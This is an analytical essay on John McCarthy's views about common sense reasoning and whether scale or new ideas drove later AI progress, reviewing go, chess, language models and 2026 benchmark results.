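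### Measuring a building with a barometer

McCarthy thought the key to human-level AI was coping with the common sense informatic situation, in which nobody can specify in advance which facts will matter. He liked to illustrate it with an exam question from the *American Journal of Physics*, asking students to find the height of a building using a barometer. In *From Here to Human-Level AI*, McCarthy gave the expected method, which is to read the barometer at the bottom and top of the building and multiply the difference by the ratio of mercury's density to air's. If the column of mercury is 4 millimetres shorter on the roof, and mercury is about 11,300 times as dense as air, the building is about 45 metres tall.

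But a student might also:

- drop the barometer from the roof and time its fall, which would take about three seconds
- compare its shadow with the building's (if a 90-centimetre barometer casts a 60-centimetre shadow, a 30-metre shadow means a 45-metre building)
- lower it on a string and measure the string
- ignore it, count fifteen storeys and allow ten feet for each
- offer it to the janitor in exchange for the answer.

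McCarthy asked what someone would need to know to grade these answers. The grader needs facts about falling objects, shadows, string and janitors, and the next student may think of an answer that requires other facts. Even applying the physics takes common sense. The law of falling bodies gives the right height only if the barometer falls clear of the walls, so anyone using it has to know something about the shapes of buildings.

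MYCIN, a 1970s program that recommended treatments for blood infections, avoided this difficulty because its designers had already decided which facts it would use. McCarthy wrote that it did better than medical students or practising doctors, provided its users respected its limits. It had categories for bacteria, symptoms and treatments, but none for patients, hospitals or death, so it could not detect that a two-week treatment was pointless because the patient would die in the first week.

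### Penguins and other exceptions

Circumscription, McCarthy's method of nonmonotonic reasoning, handles the bird and the penguin with five sentences, in which A, B and C are ways of being abnormal:

1. A thing does not fly, unless it is abnormal in way A.
2. Birds are abnormal in way A.
3. A bird flies, unless it is abnormal in way B.
4. Penguins are abnormal in way B.
5. A penguin does not fly, unless it is abnormal in way C.

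The program assumes that nothing is abnormal unless the sentences force it to be. If it learns that Tweety is a bird, nothing makes Tweety abnormal in way B, so it concludes that Tweety flies. If it then learns that Tweety is a penguin, sentence 4 makes Tweety abnormal in way B. Sentence 3 no longer applies, and sentence 5 gives the opposite conclusion, although nobody has deleted anything. McCarthy derived the general result

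flies(x) ≡ bird(x) ∧ ¬penguin(x)

which means that the things that fly are exactly the birds that are not penguins. That is wrong about bats and aeroplanes, but it is a sensible conclusion for a program that has never heard of either.

McCarthy had hoped that simple theories of abnormality like this one would be enough to formalize common sense. "That didn't work out when I tried it," he wrote, though he still expected some single method of nonmonotonic reasoning to work.

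### Adding facts to a puzzle

In the missionaries and cannibals puzzle, three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that holds two. If the cannibals ever outnumber the missionaries on either bank, they eat them. Textbooks usually reduce the puzzle to three digits, for the missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank. One solution is then

331 → 310 → 321 → 300 → 311 → 110 → 221 → 020 → 031 → 010 → 021 → 000.

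There are only 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 combinations of digits, so a student can easily write a program to search them. McCarthy wanted to know what happens when somebody adds a fact. McCarthy (2003), in *Elaboration Tolerance*, listed twenty examples, including these:

| Added fact | What a person concludes |
|---|---|
| There are four missionaries and four cannibals | Nobody can solve the puzzle |
| There is one oar on each bank, and a boat with two people needs both | Send a cannibal for the other oar, then proceed as before |
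| One of the missionaries is Jesus Christ | Four of each can cross, because he can walk on water |
| There is a bridge | Any number can cross |
| Everyone has a different hat | The hats make no difference |

A person can learn each new fact from one more sentence. The three-digit program can't represent an oar or a bridge, so a programmer has to rebuild it to add either one. McCarthy complained in 1978 that with computers it was as though all education were "by brain surgery".

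McCarthy wanted a logical language that would tolerate new facts as well as English does for a reader with ordinary background knowledge, and he wrote that he had not achieved it. *Elaboration Tolerance Through Object-Orientation* (2004) covers 19 of his variants of a puzzle in a logic called TAL-C, but specialists did this work, and only for that puzzle.

People can get the variants wrong too. McCarthy first wrote that if the boat held three, four missionaries and four cannibals could cross but five of each could not. Joohyung Lee showed that five of each could. In another variant, there is a one in ten chance that a cannibal alone in the boat will steal it, and McCarthy thought a program should infer a 0.9 chance of success. But a cannibal rows alone four times in the solution above, so independent risks would give 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. His answer would be right if the one in ten were the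 chance that all the cannibals are thieves. He saw that the sentence was ambiguous, so a solver also has to decide which meaning the speaker intends.

### Working out what is behind the data

McCarthy's last example concerns the difference between what a machine observes and what is really there. In *Roofs and Boxes*, McCarthy (1998) described a ball rolling without friction in a rectangular arena. The ball bounces off the walls and some boxes, and roofs hide it in places. Once a second, a device records 1 if the ball is visible and 0 if it is under a roof. An observer who sees only these digits has to predict the next ones.

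In a simple case, the ball runs back and forth at one metre a second between walls ten metres apart, and a roof covers the stretch from six to eight metres. The record then repeats every twenty seconds: two 0s, four 1s, two 0s, twelve 1s. Somebody who suspects a hidden ball can work out that the roof is two metres wide and that the ball takes four seconds to go from the roof to the nearer wall and back, and twelve to the farther one and back.

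A program that only looks for repetition predicts just as well here, until something changes. McCarthy imagined giving the observer a button that turns the ball's path by a hundredth of a degree. The digits continue as before for a while, then begin to differ. Somebody who has worked out the layout can predict the change, but the old pattern no longer helps.

McCarthy used this example to argue against treating sequence prediction as the model problem for AI. He granted that a program with the idea of roofs and boxes could fit their positions to the record, given enough data and computing, but he thought the hard part was having the idea. He was still working on this kind of problem in August 2006, when he told students at Imperial College London about progress on a puzzle he had set in 1999. According to *The elephant in the dark* (2006), he complained that most machine learning research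 had been about classifying appearances.

### "More of the same"

In the 2004 slides McCarthy said that "more of the same" would not produce human-level AI. His three examples were another thousandfold increase in computer speed, more facts of the same kind in Cyc, and bigger neural nets. Cyc is a database of common sense facts that people write by hand, and McCarthy called it "large but spotty" in 2007.

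Later in the same slides he qualified the answer about neural nets, writing that approaches that imitate biology "should work eventually" but would have to become more general. He also accepted that a learning system might reach human level without anyone understanding how it represented what it knew. He preferred logic because success with it would bring that understanding, and he called it the most awkward approach "except for all the others that have been tried". In 2007 he compared the two approaches to racers who both "seem to be walking".

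A neural network of human-level ability would therefore refute McCarthy only if it was simply a bigger version of the networks he knew in 2004.

McCarthy has been right about Cyc so far. Its staff kept adding facts for decades, but it did not reach human level, and the leading AI systems of 2026 learn mainly from text and other data.

His claim about speed is also true if taken literally. The fastest computer in March 2004, Japan's Earth Simulator, did about 36 trillion operations a second. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, its leading model of 2023. The Earth Simulator would have needed nearly 18,000 years to do that many, and a machine a thousand times faster would still have needed about 18. Modern AI has used far more computation than the extra speed McCarthy dismissed would have provided.

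This is a rather technical defence, because McCarthy thought the computers of about 1977 were already fast enough. Nobody has proved him wrong, since a much more efficient program may exist, but every system that now writes fluent English needs far more computing than those machines could provide.

McCarthy answered this too, writing that whenever computers need a lot of computation to do as well as people, their designers don't understand the mechanisms that would do the task efficiently. That may be true of today's systems, but his claim in 2004 was about reaching human-level AI, and engineers might reach it with inefficient methods, without the understanding he wanted.

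### The abilities he named

McCarthy's lists of missing abilities offer a fairer test, because he wrote them down before anyone knew which methods would succeed.

| What was missing | When he said so | Position by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Good play at go | 2004 and 2007 | Reached in 2015–16 |
| Champion chess without excessive computation | 1978 | Nearly reached in 2024, for fast games |
| Learning a science from textbooks on the Web | 2005 | Largely reached, by training on vast amounts of text |
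| Taking in a new fact without redesign | 2003 and 2004 | Routine in conversation, though not fully reliable |
| Finding and removing keys from a pocket | 2004 | Partly reached: robots handle objects less reliably than people |
| Revising its own concepts without a person's help | 2004 | Disputed |
| Observing its own mental state | 2004 | Disputed |

Go is the clearest success. In 2007 McCarthy called go programs "very bad players" and their weakness scandalous. He thought they were weak because nobody had programmed a computer to divide the board into parts, analyse each separately and then consider how they interact, as a player has to. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1 in March 2016.

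AlphaGo combined search with neural networks that had learned from human games and from playing against itself. One network suggested moves and another estimated from the whole board who was winning. Nobody programmed it to divide the board into parts. Against Fan Hui, it examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had in its chess match, so it wasn't simply Deep Blue's approach on a bigger machine.

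McCarthy's diagnosis was partly right, though. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, a program much stronger than any person. One of its tricks was to let KataGo form a ring of stones and then surround the ring. KataGo failed to recognize that the ring was in danger. An amateur learned the trick and beat KataGo too. KataGo had misjudged how one group of stones stood in relation to its neighbours, and McCarthy thought go programs lacked this kind of analysis.

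Chess programs now need less computation during a game too. Ruoss and colleagues (2024), in *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, trained a network that chose moves without looking ahead and reached a rating of 2895 against people in fast online games. Much of the computation had come earlier, when Stockfish, a conventional program that searches heavily, produced the roughly 15 billion position assessments that the network learned from.

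### Learning by reading

In *The Logical Road to Human Level AI*, McCarthy (2005) wrote that no existing program could learn any branch of science from textbooks on the Web. Large language models, which learn by predicting the next piece of text, have since learned enough science from writing to solve difficult problems in physics, chemistry and biology. But they train on more text than anyone could read in thousands of lifetimes, while a student learns from a few books.

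Google's Gemini team (2024) ran a test closer to McCarthy's in *Gemini 1.5*. They gave a model a grammar book, a word list and roughly 400 translated sentences for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. The model then translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material.

In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*, Aycock and colleagues (2024) examined where this ability came from. They found that almost all the benefit came from the book's translated examples, and very little from its explanations of grammar. The models they tested are now two years old, and newer ones may learn more from the explanations.

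Elaboration tolerance has also improved a great deal. If a user tells a chatbot that the river has a bridge, it will usually answer that the puzzle has become trivial. But models could still fail at ordinary versions without a bridge. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee and colleagues (2025) reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed a close relative of the missionaries and cannibals puzzle, with three pairs of people and a solution of eleven crossings.

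The same experiment included versions with six or more pairs and a boat for three. Critics pointed out that these can't be solved, because five pairs is the limit with a boat that size, as Lee had found for McCarthy's puzzle. The researchers had therefore marked models as failing at an impossible task. This doesn't explain Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failure with three pairs, but it was an early reasoning model, so its result is weak evidence about the models of 2026.

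### Whether predictors learn about the world

*Roofs and Boxes* bears directly on language models, because they are trained to predict sequences. McCarthy's example would count against them if they learned only patterns of words. But his argument also suggests that if knowing about hidden objects is the best way to predict a sequence, training a powerful enough model to predict it could lead the model to discover those objects.

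Li and colleagues (2022) described an example of this in *Emergent World Representations*. They trained a small network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves, without showing it a board. They could then read the position of the pieces from the network's internal activity. When they altered that activity to match a different position, the network usually predicted moves that were legal in the new position.

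Vafa and colleagues (2024) got a less encouraging result in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. Their network learned from taxi routes in New York and gave almost perfect directions, but the map they reconstructed from its answers contained impossible streets. When they closed 1% of the streets, its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 67%. Closing the streets was much like pressing McCarthy's button, because the network's predictions were good until somebody changed the world slightly.

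Both networks were tiny by current standards. Together they show that training on prediction can produce knowledge of hidden objects but doesn't guarantee it, so McCarthy was wrong if he thought this was impossible. He was right that good predictions alone don't prove a system has understood what lies behind its data.

### Results from 2026

ARC-AGI-3 is the recent test most like *Roofs and Boxes*. It consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the aim by trying things. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best of the leading models scored about 0.5%. In September, the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context during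 a long game.

The lower score is better for comparing different companies' models, because the standard software treats every model alike. The higher score shows what Astra can do when it has help keeping track of its earlier moves. McCarthy would have wanted to know how much of the task the engineers had done for Astra, but general help with memory doesn't give a model the rules of a game. ARC Prize did not claim that either result made Astra an artificial general intelligence.

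Progress in mathematics has been about as fast. When Epoch AI released FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of fifty research-level problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. In September 2026, Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 and then solved the last problem no AI had solved, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026). The two percentages are not strictly comparable, because Epoch had found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and revised the test.

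These problems also have definite answers, and somebody else chose the questions. On 6 October, OpenAI (2026) went further in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, publishing 722 manuscripts by a model it has not released. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. OpenAI warned that results without such proofs could contain errors, and mathematicians have had only a day to look at the manuscripts.

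The research group METR estimates the length of task that a model can complete by itself half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. This was about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 214 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025 and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR calls figures above 16 hours unreliable because its test set has too few long tasks. Even at the estimated length, a model still fails half the time, and most jobs are harder to mark than a test.

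More open-ended work has gone less well. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 investigate questions from two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. OpenAI said in September that it had built an automated "research intern", yet more than half of its successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed a person to intervene, according to *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026).

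In 2004, McCarthy wanted an agent that could revise its concepts when it met a new problem, without relying on a person. On this evidence, Astra can apparently do so within a game, but it is less clear that any system can do so over a whole research project.

### Scale or new ideas

Everyone in the dispute can agree that machines now do many things McCarthy thought they couldn't. They disagree about what made the difference.

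People who credit scale can point to GPT-3, which OpenAI built in 2020 with almost the same design as GPT-2 but more than a hundred times as many adjustable connections. It could pick up new tasks from a few examples in its instructions, which GPT-2 could do only poorly. Kaplan and colleagues (2020) found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that prediction errors fell smoothly as networks, data and computing grew. Making neural nets bigger thus brought AI at least part of the way to human level, which McCarthy had said it would not do.

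But the design they were enlarging was only three years old. GPT-2 and GPT-3 are transformers, a type of network that eight researchers, most of them at Google, introduced in 2017. A transformer lets each word draw directly on all the earlier ones, and lets chips process a whole passage at once during training. To show that scale alone was enough, supporters of that view would need to enlarge methods from 2004 and get similar results.

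Kaplan and colleagues made a small version of this comparison by testing transformers against LSTMs, a kind of network dating from 1997. The LSTMs did as well at predicting words near the start of a passage, but they stopped improving after fewer than a hundred words or parts of words, while transformers kept improving. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that switching to transformers gave about the same benefit as using seven times as much computing, with a range of roughly 3 to 46 times. They also found that increased computing had contributed more to progress than better methods had.

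A sevenfold saving is useful, but a rich laboratory could have done without it by buying more chips. The LSTMs' difficulty with long passages looks more serious, because making them bigger did not remove it in these tests. The evidence therefore gives some support to the view that the transformer was necessary, but it leaves open whether an improved version of an older network could have done the same job.

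Backpropagation is a weaker candidate for one of McCarthy's missing ideas. It calculates how much each connection in a network contributed to an error, which lets training adjust that connection. It became famous in 1986, so it might count as one of the discoveries McCarthy was waiting for in 1972, but he can't have been asking for it in 2004.

Reinforcement learning on reasoning is more recent. A model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, and training reinforces the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers. OpenAI's o1 made the method prominent in 2024, and it led to much of the later progress in mathematics and programming. Learning from success is nearly as old as AI, so the new part is applying it to a language model's long chains of reasoning.

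The origin of the transformer doesn't fit McCarthy's expectations very well either. According to MIT CSAIL's notes, he said at the 2006 symposium that human-level AI was more likely to come from individual basic research than from programmes recommended by committees. He suggested fellowships for young researchers, of whom one in twenty would make a breakthrough. The transformer came from a small group rather than a committee, but its inventors were mainly trying to improve machine translation, the sort of near-term goal that McCarthy distrusted.

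### The case that ideas are still missing

Yann LeCun, who helped develop modern neural networks, thinks the decisive ideas are still missing. He called large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence (Alliancy, 2026, *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*). He wants systems that learn how the world works from video and other sensory data, predict what matters in a situation without predicting every detail, and use those predictions to plan.

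LeCun's reasons resemble McCarthy's. In 2024 he estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about fifty times as much data through the eyes as the largest language models had from text. Much of what the child knows about objects seldom appears in writing, because everybody already knows it. In 2004 McCarthy asked what babies are born with that nobody had managed to put into a program, and suggested a grasp of lasting, flexible, three-dimensional objects.

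LeCun has been wrong about one case. In a 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he said that no model trained on text would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within a year, ordinary chatbots could correctly answer a question about this. He could reply that answering a question in words is different from predicting what will happen in a real room, but then he needs a test that measures the difference.

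To make his case, LeCun would have to correctly predict something that people can do and that larger models of the present kind will still fail at. His opponents would have to reach human-level AI without adding anything like the methods he proposes. Neither has happened yet. High scores on ARC-AGI-3 are some evidence against him, since its games test learning in unfamiliar surroundings, but those surroundings are much simpler than a kitchen.

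### What counts as a fundamental new idea

McCarthy never said how new or how fundamental an idea had to be. If any invention since 2004 counts, his claim is bound to be true, because every system built today contains something that nobody used then. But if every idea is considered mere engineering once it works, nothing could prove his critics wrong. They could have dismissed alpha-beta pruning that way, as bookkeeping that saves computer time.

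A fairer standard would require that an idea was unavailable in March 2004, that older methods cannot match it with any realistic increase in computing, and that it changes how researchers pose the problem. Backpropagation fails the first condition because it was already in use by then. The transformer meets the first condition and arguably the second, but the third is harder to establish, since earlier networks were already predicting text.

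The largest change in how researchers posed the problem was treating text prediction as a route to general ability. McCarthy tried to write down what a machine needs to know, while language models pick up much of it as a by-product of prediction. But the basic idea was old. In 1951 Claude Shannon, one of his co-organizers at Dartmouth, studied how well people predict the next letter of English, and McCarthy considered sequence prediction as a model for AI and rejected it.

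That makes it hard to judge his claim correct. The field did need a change of direction, but part of the answer was an idea he already knew, which became powerful only with better networks and vastly more computing. His claim about human-level AI also remains unsettled, because systems that excel at many tasks may still lack some human intellectual abilities. If engineers get the rest of the way by enlarging the systems of 2026, McCarthy's supporters will have to rely on ideas that already exist, chiefly the transformer. If engineers need another invention as important as that, his claim will look much stronger.
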